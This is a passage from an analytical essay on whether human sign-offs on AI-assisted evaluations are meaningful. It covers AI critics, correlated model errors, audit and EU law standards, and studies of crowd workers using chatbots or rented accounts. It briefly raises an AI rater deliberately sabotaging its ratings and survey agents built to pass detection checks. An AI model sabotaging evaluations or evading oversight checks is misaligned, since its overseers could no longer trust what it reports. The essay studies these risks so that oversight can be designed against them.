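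The 24% covers only answers that the critic had already flagged, and the contractors had just read an argument against each one, so it doesn't show that the critic helped people find four times as many real faults. Some contractors probably noticed a fault that the first rater had missed, while others may have been persuaded of a fault that wasn't there. These cases are hard to tell apart without an answer key. The contractors' confidence wouldn't be a reliable guide either, because in a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

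Jan Leike, a co-author of the CriticGPT study who later moved to Anthropic, is optimistic about AI safety research in general. But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying how to oversee "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult to evaluate reliably, and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods can't improve the results.

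Defenders of AI help can fairly reply that unaided raters don't have an answer key either, so the lack of one cannot by itself favour working alone. They can also create a partial key, as McAleese and colleagues did, by planting known faults in real work and counting how many of them people catch. This method only measures how well people find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, and the planted bugs in that study were harder to spot and more severe than the natural ones.

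Another approach is for the AI to provide things a person can check, such as evidence, tests or smaller questions. Jain and colleagues' quotations worked this way, at least at first. But the smaller questions have to be the right ones. Xu and colleagues asked a model to break up the task of deciding whether an AI was behaving deceptively in a conversation. It produced questions about the conversation's surface content, such as gardening advice, and none about deception. People's accuracy on the deception tasks did not improve.

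### Shared blind spots

CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it criticised started from the same trained model. OpenAI's later code reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes the code, according to a talk by Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. If such a model has not learned that a software library is insecure, it may use the library when writing code and then approve it when reviewing.

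Using a model from another company only partly reduces this risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions with known answers.

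A critic can be useful even if it shares an origin with the model it checks. CriticGPT caught many of ChatGPT's bugs, since a model checking for mistakes may detect ones it would have made itself. The more serious worry is mistakes that neither the model nor its critic detects, because a rater who relies on the critic is likely to miss them too.

This is also the best argument for keeping a person involved when the AI is more accurate overall. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in scientific peer review, based on 45 scientists' assessments of reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of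 human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore adds a lot of new, mostly correct criticism, but replacing the whole panel with AI loses much of its variety.

But people may judge less independently once they see the AI's answer, as the fall from 127 corrections to 71 suggests. This matters most if the human is there to guard against the AI. Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved partly because a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and partly because only people can settle what people want. On a set of detailed unsafe plans in Shi and colleagues' study, unaided panels gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% or 84.9% for panels with AI help, depending on the method. For a safety reviewer, that loss of accuracy would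 matter more than an improvement on safe plans.

Shi and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem. They suggest testing designs in which people record their own verdict before they see the AI's, or receive evidence without a verdict. These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for the ambitious claim still comes mainly from one fact-checking task. The modest claim has broader support, but Shi and colleagues' results show that even this claim can fail.

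### A company's tool and a private chatbot

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it promised its raters "explicit AI assistance". The company chose the critic, trained it for the task, and could see what the critic had written and which comments each rater deleted. By comparing people who had the tool with people who did not, it also found that the tool made people's critiques more thorough.

When a contractor privately asks a chatbot for help with a label, the developer doesn't know which model the contractor used, what the model wrote or whether the contractor considered rejecting it. The developer also can't keep the label out of the sample it uses to test LLM judges, and Schroeder and colleagues found that AI help with the labels in such a sample can greatly inflate a judge's score.

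A careful contractor with a private chatbot may produce labels as good as those from the official tool. Undisclosed use is still a problem even if the labels are correct, because the developer needs to know how people made its labels to work out how often they are correct and where they tend to go wrong. The view is therefore much more persuasive when it requires disclosure, even though the developer can't confirm from a log of accepted comments that the rater read the code.

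The companies have described the AI's role in sign-offs but have given much less evidence about the quality of the resulting judgments. Trębacz reports in a talk that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) and that about 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Developers may like a reviewer that misses serious faults, and Trębacz names over-reliance on it as a new risk. Leike writes that Claude does most of the transcript reading for alignment research at Anthropic. An AI judge also scores the company's automated alignment audits, which Leike calls "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

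None of the complementarity experiments tested decisions to approve a model for deployment. A manager who reads Claude's summary of ten thousand transcripts may well judge better than one who reads fifty unaided. A company could test this by planting known faults in the transcripts and comparing what managers catch with and without the summary.

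## The view that a signature assigns responsibility, not authorship

According to the third view, a signature shows outsiders who must answer for the work, but not who did it. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and chief executives sign accounts that their finance departments prepared, as most people who rely on those documents know. A manager can likewise approve a model after reading a summary of the test results without pretending to have done the testing.

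People who hold this view think delegation is normal but signing without adequate supervision is wrong. For example, they would fault a vice president for approving a safety case without opening it, whether people or an AI system wrote it. They think a vice president who questions the team and sends back a weak section before signing has done the job, even though every judgment in the document began with someone else.

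There are good reasons for one person to sign for work that others did. The decision to release a model can depend on tests of its knowledge of biology, its hacking ability and its honesty, and hardly anyone could do all of them well. If each specialist signed only for their own part, no one would be responsible for whether the parts together justified a release. Naming one person in advance also makes it harder to shift blame afterwards, and gives that person a reason to ask awkward questions before signing.

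### How auditing makes delegation work

Financial auditors have detailed rules for signing off on other people's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, makes one person, the engagement partner, primarily responsible for each audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the partner can delegate testing and some supervision, but this help "does not replace or reduce the engagement partner's responsibility".

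The partner and any supervisors who help must tell staff what each procedure is meant to achieve and instruct them to report significant problems. They then review whether the staff did the work, whether it achieved its purpose and whether the results support the conclusions. Supervision should be closer when the work is riskier and when the staff are less able.

The partner cannot delegate all of the review but doesn't have to repeat the audit team's tests. Before the firm releases its report, the partner must read enough of the documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, made appropriate judgments on significant matters and gathered enough evidence for its conclusions.

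A partner can also rely on people with expertise the partner lacks. If the firm's own specialist values an unusual asset, the partner or another supervisor checks that the valuation fits the other evidence. If the specialist had no reasonable basis for an assumption, the supervisor would ordinarily have to arrange more work. An executive with no training in biology could question a biosecurity team's report in much the same way.

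A companion standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, covers the written record. In the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, the audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to determine who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. The team must also keep information that contradicts its final conclusions on significant matters, and members who disagree with those conclusions should record their disagreement. A spoken explanation is not enough to fill a gap later found in the file. Firms must keep the file for at least seven years, and anyone who adds to it after its completion must give a name, a date and a reason. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, a recent amendment cut the maximum time for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, which leaves less time to tidy up the record afterwards.

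Auditors therefore record responsibility and authorship separately. The file shows who did each piece of work, and the report carries the firm's signature. According to an SEC notice, the PCAOB adopted further rules in 2015 to make the responsible partner's identity more transparent.

This separation makes the third view stricter than it first appears. A head of red teaming can honestly sign for severity ratings that other people assigned. But if the file credits a biologist with a rating that came from a chatbot, the file is false. The head of red teaming may have trusted the rating because of the biologist's expertise and skipped the questions that a chatbot's rating would call for.

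The comparison with auditing is also weaker when an AI system did the work. Junior auditors have their own duty to raise significant concerns, and they can lose their jobs for hiding a problem. An AI model that summarises transcripts does not face that risk. A developer can instruct it to report doubts, but the signer would need test results to know how reliably it does so. Partners are also supposed to adjust their supervision to each staff member's ability, and an executive may know much less about a model's weaknesses than a partner knows about a colleague's.

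Outside inspectors can also read audit files, whereas the public sees little of the release reviews at AI companies. Even in auditing, the standards establish only what partners should do, not how many of them do it.

The third view is much less useful for preference labels. A data vendor could answer for its labels by refunding the buyer for a bad batch, without knowing exactly who made each one, but if a chatbot made the choices, the refund wouldn't make them human preferences.

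### Where the law looks past the signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

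The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

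The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise the law's protection would have a gap, since the agency could refuse to explain the score on the ground that it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it had not calculated.

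Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the court's ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible for the final step has real power to decide differently. The test is whether the earlier automated result was decisive, so the court did not need to find that any bank employee had been careless.

Even a careful banker would follow a very accurate score most of the time, so high agreement with the score doesn't show that the banker contributes nothing. To find out, an investigator would have to look at cases where the score is wrong, for example by planting errors. The banker's contribution matters less under Article 22, because the score determines the outcome either way and the applicant needs an explanation from whoever produced it.

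The court's reasoning is useful here, although Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data companies process and does not directly apply to the release of a model. If a safety committee approves nearly every model an AI grader passes and rejects nearly every model the grader fails, outsiders may learn more by examining the grader than by questioning the committee.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act instead lists what a human overseer must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education and credit scoring. Providers must enable overseers, as appropriate, to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

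The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. For this one use, the Act comes close to the first view because it requires particular people to form the judgment themselves.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Even after those dates, Article 14 will concern people who oversee a high-risk system in use, not an executive deciding whether to release a general-purpose model.

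Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness will achieve much by itself. Providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. Automation bias can also come from heavy workloads and poor training, which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 of the Act requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions no one can say for certain what an unbiased overseer would have concluded. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a company could comply with both articles and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

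### Blame without control

A signature can put the blame on someone who could not have prevented the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they misjudged the level. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

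Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after its pilots failed to recover from such a handover. Because the autopilot had met its specification, the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have malfunctioned.

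An AI company could create the same problem by testing a summarising tool in isolation and then giving a reviewer one afternoon to check its summary of ten thousand transcripts. If the summary omitted a dangerous result, the records would still show that the tool had met its specification and that the reviewer had signed off.

Defenders of the third view can accept this criticism, because it is about holding the wrong people responsible. An audit partner can demand more evidence or supervise the staff more closely, while Elish's operators had little control over the systems they worked with. The remedy is to hold responsible the people who control the schedule and the tools, which would especially protect junior reviewers. A vice president usually has much more control than a plant operator, although a vice president who would be fired for delaying a launch may have less than the title suggests.

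Elish also acknowledges that blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. An AI company with good records would similarly have a better chance of finding out who was at fault. Elish's argument concerns public blame rather than legal liability, so it doesn't establish how a court would treat the person who signed.

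### Oversight that people cannot perform

Making the right person responsible does not help much if the signer can't recognise a bad recommendation. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People tend to follow inaccurate recommendations and reject accurate ones, so the power to override an algorithm may not improve decisions.

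Green's second argument is that the promise of human oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when passing sentence. The court acknowledged that the score was imperfect but relied on judges to exercise discretion. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, their discretion has helped to justify the tool without providing the expected protection. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the same reliance on human oversight in more recent American proposals for governing public-sector AI.

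One reply is that the evidence is less uniform than this suggests. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Another reply is that Green's evidence concerns people who review individual cases, often in large numbers, while a company approves few models and can spend weeks on each. But if executives rely on an AI system's summary of the tests, they have a similar problem. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggestions corrected fewer of its mistakes than people working without them.

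Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight and leave decisions to algorithms. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This largely fits the third view, because the institution answers for the whole arrangement instead of leaving a junior official to answer for each result. The main difference is that Green wants evidence before anyone relies on the signer, whereas a signature identifies who is responsible after a failure. For an AI system that could cause irreversible harm, requiring the evidence first makes more sense.

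### What a meaningful signature needs

The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other relevant information instead of depending on its recommendation. Together with the audit partner's duties, these elements suggest a minimum standard for someone who approves an AI model.

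The signer should understand the conclusion, the main evidence for and against it, and who or what produced that evidence. If an AI system graded the tests or summarised the results, the signer should know what kinds of mistakes it makes and roughly how often. The signer doesn't need to be able to run the tests, but should be able to say what result would have made them refuse. Someone who cannot say this probably doesn't understand the decision well enough to make it.

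The signer also needs time, before the approval takes effect, to read the significant findings and recorded disagreements and to look at some of the underlying evidence. An executive who has two hours to review a file with 40 significant findings can spend three minutes on each. That may be enough if a capable deputy has already examined the findings and written down the reasons for each conclusion. If the executive must review ten such files in the same two hours, each finding gets 18 seconds, and the executive can do little more than trust the deputy. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green similarly observes that the human overseers of Google's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

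Finally, a refusal must stop or delay the release. The signer should be able to approve, refuse, or ask for more tests without risking a job or a bonus. A good signer may send work back several times before approving it, so a lack of formal refusals would not prove that the signer was powerless. A record of those requests would help outsiders judge whether the signer had power. If someone more senior can overrule the refusal, as OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, that person should sign for the release and meet the same conditions.

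## How common it is in data labelling

It is hard to detect when a rater who has to choose between two chatbot answers copies the choice from another chatbot. The choice itself contains almost no evidence of copying, and the rater has good reason not to admit it. Researchers have therefore measured AI use mostly among people who had to write something, such as a summary or an answer to an open survey question. Contractors in AI training have told reporters that the practice exists, but their accounts don't show how common it is. Published figures for AI use range from under 1% to 84%, largely because researchers counted different things on different platforms.

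### Medical summaries in 2023

The first measurement came in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL offered Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries from 44 people. The task suits a chatbot well, since it takes a person several minutes and a chatbot only seconds. But the summaries had to be written by humans, because the researchers had borrowed the task from an older experiment on how information gets lost when people retell it.

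Ready-made detectors were not good enough. One, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. The researchers instead trained their own classifier on human summaries from the older experiment and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. This classifier was right about 99% of the time on test summaries.

Their well-known estimate of 33–46% comes from applying two cut-offs to the new summaries. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 a better than even chance of being AI-written, and 15 a chance of at least 98%. The range leaves out the uncertainty from having so few summaries. With that included, the true share could plausibly have been from 20% to 61%.

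The researchers also recorded typing and pasting, which the classifier did not use. The classifier labelled all five of the entirely typed summaries as human-written. Another thirteen summaries contained pasted text but shared less than a tenth of their wording with the original abstract. At the stricter cut-off, the classifier labelled ten of those as AI-written. This is decent evidence that the classifier works, although some workers may have pasted text they had written themselves in a word processor.

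A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic studies. They did not tell the workers whether AI was allowed. The classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries, and the estimate rose to 35.4% after a correction for the classifier's known errors. It flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others.

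The researchers then tried to prevent AI use among 720 workers, whom they split into nine groups. Some workers saw no request about AI, some saw an indirect request to use their own words, and the rest saw a direct request not to use language models. The researchers also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each group.

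| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut the estimated share of AI-written summaries by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. Even with the strictest combinations, roughly one summary in six looked AI-written.

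Workers also reported whether they had used ChatGPT. Among those who faced no hurdle, 15.8% of workers who saw no request admitted using it, compared with 3.0% of those who saw the direct request. The classifier's estimate of use fell much less, from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request seems to have led more people to hide their use than to stop. The evidence was strongest against 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in pieces of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using it. A vendor that relied on confessions would therefore miss most of the workers who used ChatGPT.

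Preventing AI use also meant that summaries kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of them, compared with 31% for the others. When workers saw the direct request, even the summaries classified as human kept slightly fewer. A buyer who checks only for quality may therefore reward the AI use it wants to stop.

These studies estimate the rate of AI use for one kind of task in mid-2023 at roughly a third when there was no rule against it, and a sixth when there was a rule and an obstacle to using AI. The estimates don't show how often AI replaced the worker's own judgment, because the classifier could not distinguish a worker who submitted ChatGPT's summary unread from one who asked it to tidy up a draft. The follow-up also warns against equating AI use with cheating, and the workers who had received no instructions about AI had not broken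 any rule.

### Survey answers in 2025

More recent measurements come mainly from surveys. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people in July and August 2025 to answer a five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open questions. They flagged people who both copied text from the questionnaire and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, and people who admitted using AI.

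The researchers ran the same questionnaire on two platforms and required the same high approval rating on both. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) for AI use on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. With samples this small, the flagged share could be from about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. How much AI use a developer can expect therefore seems to depend heavily on where it recruits its raters.

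Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. Someone who wrote every answer in a word processor would appear to have used it, while someone who retyped a chatbot's answer would not. Like the EPFL researchers, they counted a sentence corrected by AI the same as an answer written entirely by AI.

Their attempts at prevention gave mixed results. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none of them, down from four, but a drop that small could easily be luck. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. In that group, 29.4% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and some of these apparently came from people who could no longer paste a chatbot's answer.

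A larger study, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, found a similar rate on Prolific. It covers 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. A program flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared the keystrokes with each flagged answer by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted text that probably came from an AI system or another person, although the studies had measures to deter this.

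The estimates of AI use on Prolific, a third in 2023 and a tenth in 2025, are not comparable because the tasks and detection methods differed. A short opinion about drones takes much less work than a medical summary, so workers have less reason to use AI for it. The 2023 classifier examined the wording and flagged some summaries whose writers had copied nothing, while the 2025 studies relied mostly on records of typing and pasting.

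Several other figures can't serve as rates for a typical task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious signs of AI in "up to 45%" of submissions, including participants writing that they did not experience confusion the way humans do. That is the worst case, and the figure for an average batch would be lower. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of 100 researchers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These figures count researchers who noticed at least one case, so they could be high even if very few workers used AI.

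Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. In contrast, none of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI for the drone questionnaire. People may be more willing to admit a habit than to admit breaking the rules of the study they are taking.

### What contractors in AI training report

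Most of the workers in these studies earned small sums from academics. People who train commercial models often have longer contracts, harder tasks and a vendor that watches for AI use. The evidence about them comes from journalists.

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Contractors who suspect that a colleague used AI post examples of the work in Slack channels and ask whether it is AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes.

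One internal document that Cox obtained mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. If a vendor dismissed 300 people from a project of ten thousand for using AI, the share caught would be 3%, but the share who had used AI could be 4% or 40%, depending on how many went unnoticed. The posts in the Slack channels can't be used to estimate that share either, because people post only work that already looks suspicious.

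Cox also obtained instructions for the contractors who review other contractors' work, and the advice in them suggests the vendor can't measure the rate precisely. Reviewers must not run AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the instructions. They should judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead of a single clue, and they must not tell the person what made them suspicious, in case that helps the person hide AI use. Mercor says it removes a contractor once it confirms AI use. A count of removals would therefore leave out cases that reviewers suspected but could not confirm.

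New Scientist published a similar investigation in mid-2026. Benja (2026) summarised it for an Albanian technology site on 8 July in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, reporting that many people paid to train the most advanced models used chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. In an excerpt reposted by Infrapink, a forum user, a trainer whom New Scientist calls Alice says she feels no guilt about using ChatGPT. She finds it easy to avoid detection by telling the chatbot to leave out the usual signs of AI writing, and thinks only "the sloppiest of users" get caught.

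Another trainer, called Bob, worked for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. After using AI against the rules himself, he was promoted and had to catch other people doing it. A monitoring program took screenshots of workers' desktops at random times, and he checked them for chatbots. According to Bob, the managers wavered between tolerating AI and banning it.

These witnesses had direct knowledge, and several described their own conduct, so there is little reason to doubt that the practice exists in commercial AI training. They can't establish how common it is. Reporters looking for cheating will hear more from people who cheat than from people who don't, and a contractor who sees AI use "all the time" may be working on an unusually bad project.

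### Accounts that someone else uses

The credited person may also have handed the work to another human. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how two reporters investigated the trade in accounts on AI training platforms, mainly Outlier. They found Facebook groups where people bought, sold and rented accounts.

The trade exists because Outlier bases pay on the usual wages in each worker's country, so it pays much more in Europe and North America than in Kenya or India. A worker in Nairobi can earn more by using a Canadian's account. To get past the location checks, the worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in Canada. The account's owner passes the identity check, and the worker does the tasks.

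One of the reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account with Spanish papers. He said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. In another role, a reporter offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the tasks, and six people in Kenya replied. One said the offer was "not bad", but that the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. He offered to do mathematics, chemistry and biology on accounts from any country, and showed the reporter a Canadian account he had used the week before. Another sent pictures of work he had done on an Italian account.

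Sellers in such groups have a reason to exaggerate. The reporters paid $100 for one account and received only a demand for another $50, so some of the apparent trade is fraud against the buyers. The man who sent pictures of his Italian work is more credible than someone who only claims to run a large business.

Outlier did not answer directly when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. It replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. There is some evidence that it enforces its rules. A man who managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student working for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun banning many more people. But verification at sign-up can't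 establish who does the tasks, because in this trade the person who passes the check is often a real resident who then lets someone else log in.

Academic platforms have the same problem. AlgorithmWatch saw Prolific accounts for sale. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers. Litman also showed that some apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English and wanted the survey fee.

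None of these investigations measured the share of accounts used by someone other than the owner, but two of the survey studies offer hints. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their Mechanical Turk participants connected from closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. In the study of 928 people, those who had submitted outsourced text were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant. Both patterns could come from one person running several accounts, but people in the same family or university may also share an address.

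If a developer pays for Canadians' opinions on what counts as polite, and a Kenyan rents a Canadian's account to do the work, the developer will record the Kenyan's preferences as a Canadian's. The person renting the account may also use a chatbot to answer, in which case neither they nor the account's owner made the judgment.

### Programs that complete whole surveys

Some of the lowest estimates and most alarming claims about AI in online research concern AI agents rather than people who paste in a chatbot's answers. Someone who pastes still opens the page and does at least some of the clicking, while an agent can do everything from reading the first question to submitting the last answer. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls this "full delegation" and distinguishes it from "partial mediation", in which AI shapes only some of a person's responses.

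Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that full delegation was possible by building an agent that took surveys in the character of a human respondent and passed standard checks 99.8% of the time. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. The study shows what a skilled programmer could do in 2025, but not how many people were doing it.

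Prolific funded a study of how many were. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 responses in 13 samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector that Prolific had built flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. (The study's own abstract counts ten platforms and gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.)

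Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, which fill in forms without understanding them. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three real chatbots that the researchers ran through the survey beat the human participants on nearly every measure. This is good evidence about the flagged responses, but it doesn't show whether capable agents produced any of the others, because an agent that evaded the detector would not have been flagged.

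Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the study, pointed out to Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it because the company hasn't given them access to the detector. Both objections are fair. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The participants also had high approval ratings, which may have kept out some of the worst accounts. But Gordon co-authored the 2023 follow-up that found AI use in about a third of summaries on Prolific, so the company's researchers have published results unfavourable to it before.

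The low figure is also easier to accept because it excludes people who use chatbots to improve their answers. The Prolific-funded study treats them as a separate matter, and reports that its evidence on them was consistent with other recent work. Prolific offers researchers separate checks for agents and bots and for AI-written text. So fewer than 1% of responses on Prolific may come from agents while 8 or 9% of participants paste in text they did not write. The same distinction helps explain why one study flagged 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and another flagged 84%.

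A rival study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. To check the tests, the researchers had given them to people in person, and 2.4% failed. People probably pay more attention in a laboratory than at home, so the tests may wrongly fail more people online. They may also fail some people who paste text. Either would narrow the gap with Prolific's figures, but is unlikely to explain a rate of 41%.

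Claims about agents have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* accepts a critic's demonstration that the timing of responses could not establish that bots had entered Prolific, though it still considers online studies vulnerable. Its authors had earlier suggested, from timing patterns in one of their datasets, that bots might already have done so.

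Commercial agents sometimes refuse to do the work, which may have kept the numbers down. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browser agents to complete their drone survey, using several prompts and versions of the survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. An agent built to take surveys, like Westwood's, may not refuse. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now but expects agents' abilities to keep improving.

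### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A flagged rate differs from a true rate, because a detector misses some AI use and raises some false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate combines the two:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

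Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take the 16% on Mechanical Turk, and assume that the detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 2.4% of people, so that its specificity is 97.6%:

(0.16 + 0.976 − 1) / (1 + 0.976 − 1) = 0.136 / 0.976 ≈ 13.9%

In a group of 1,000, about 139 responses would be real cases and about 21 would be false alarms, which makes 160 flags.

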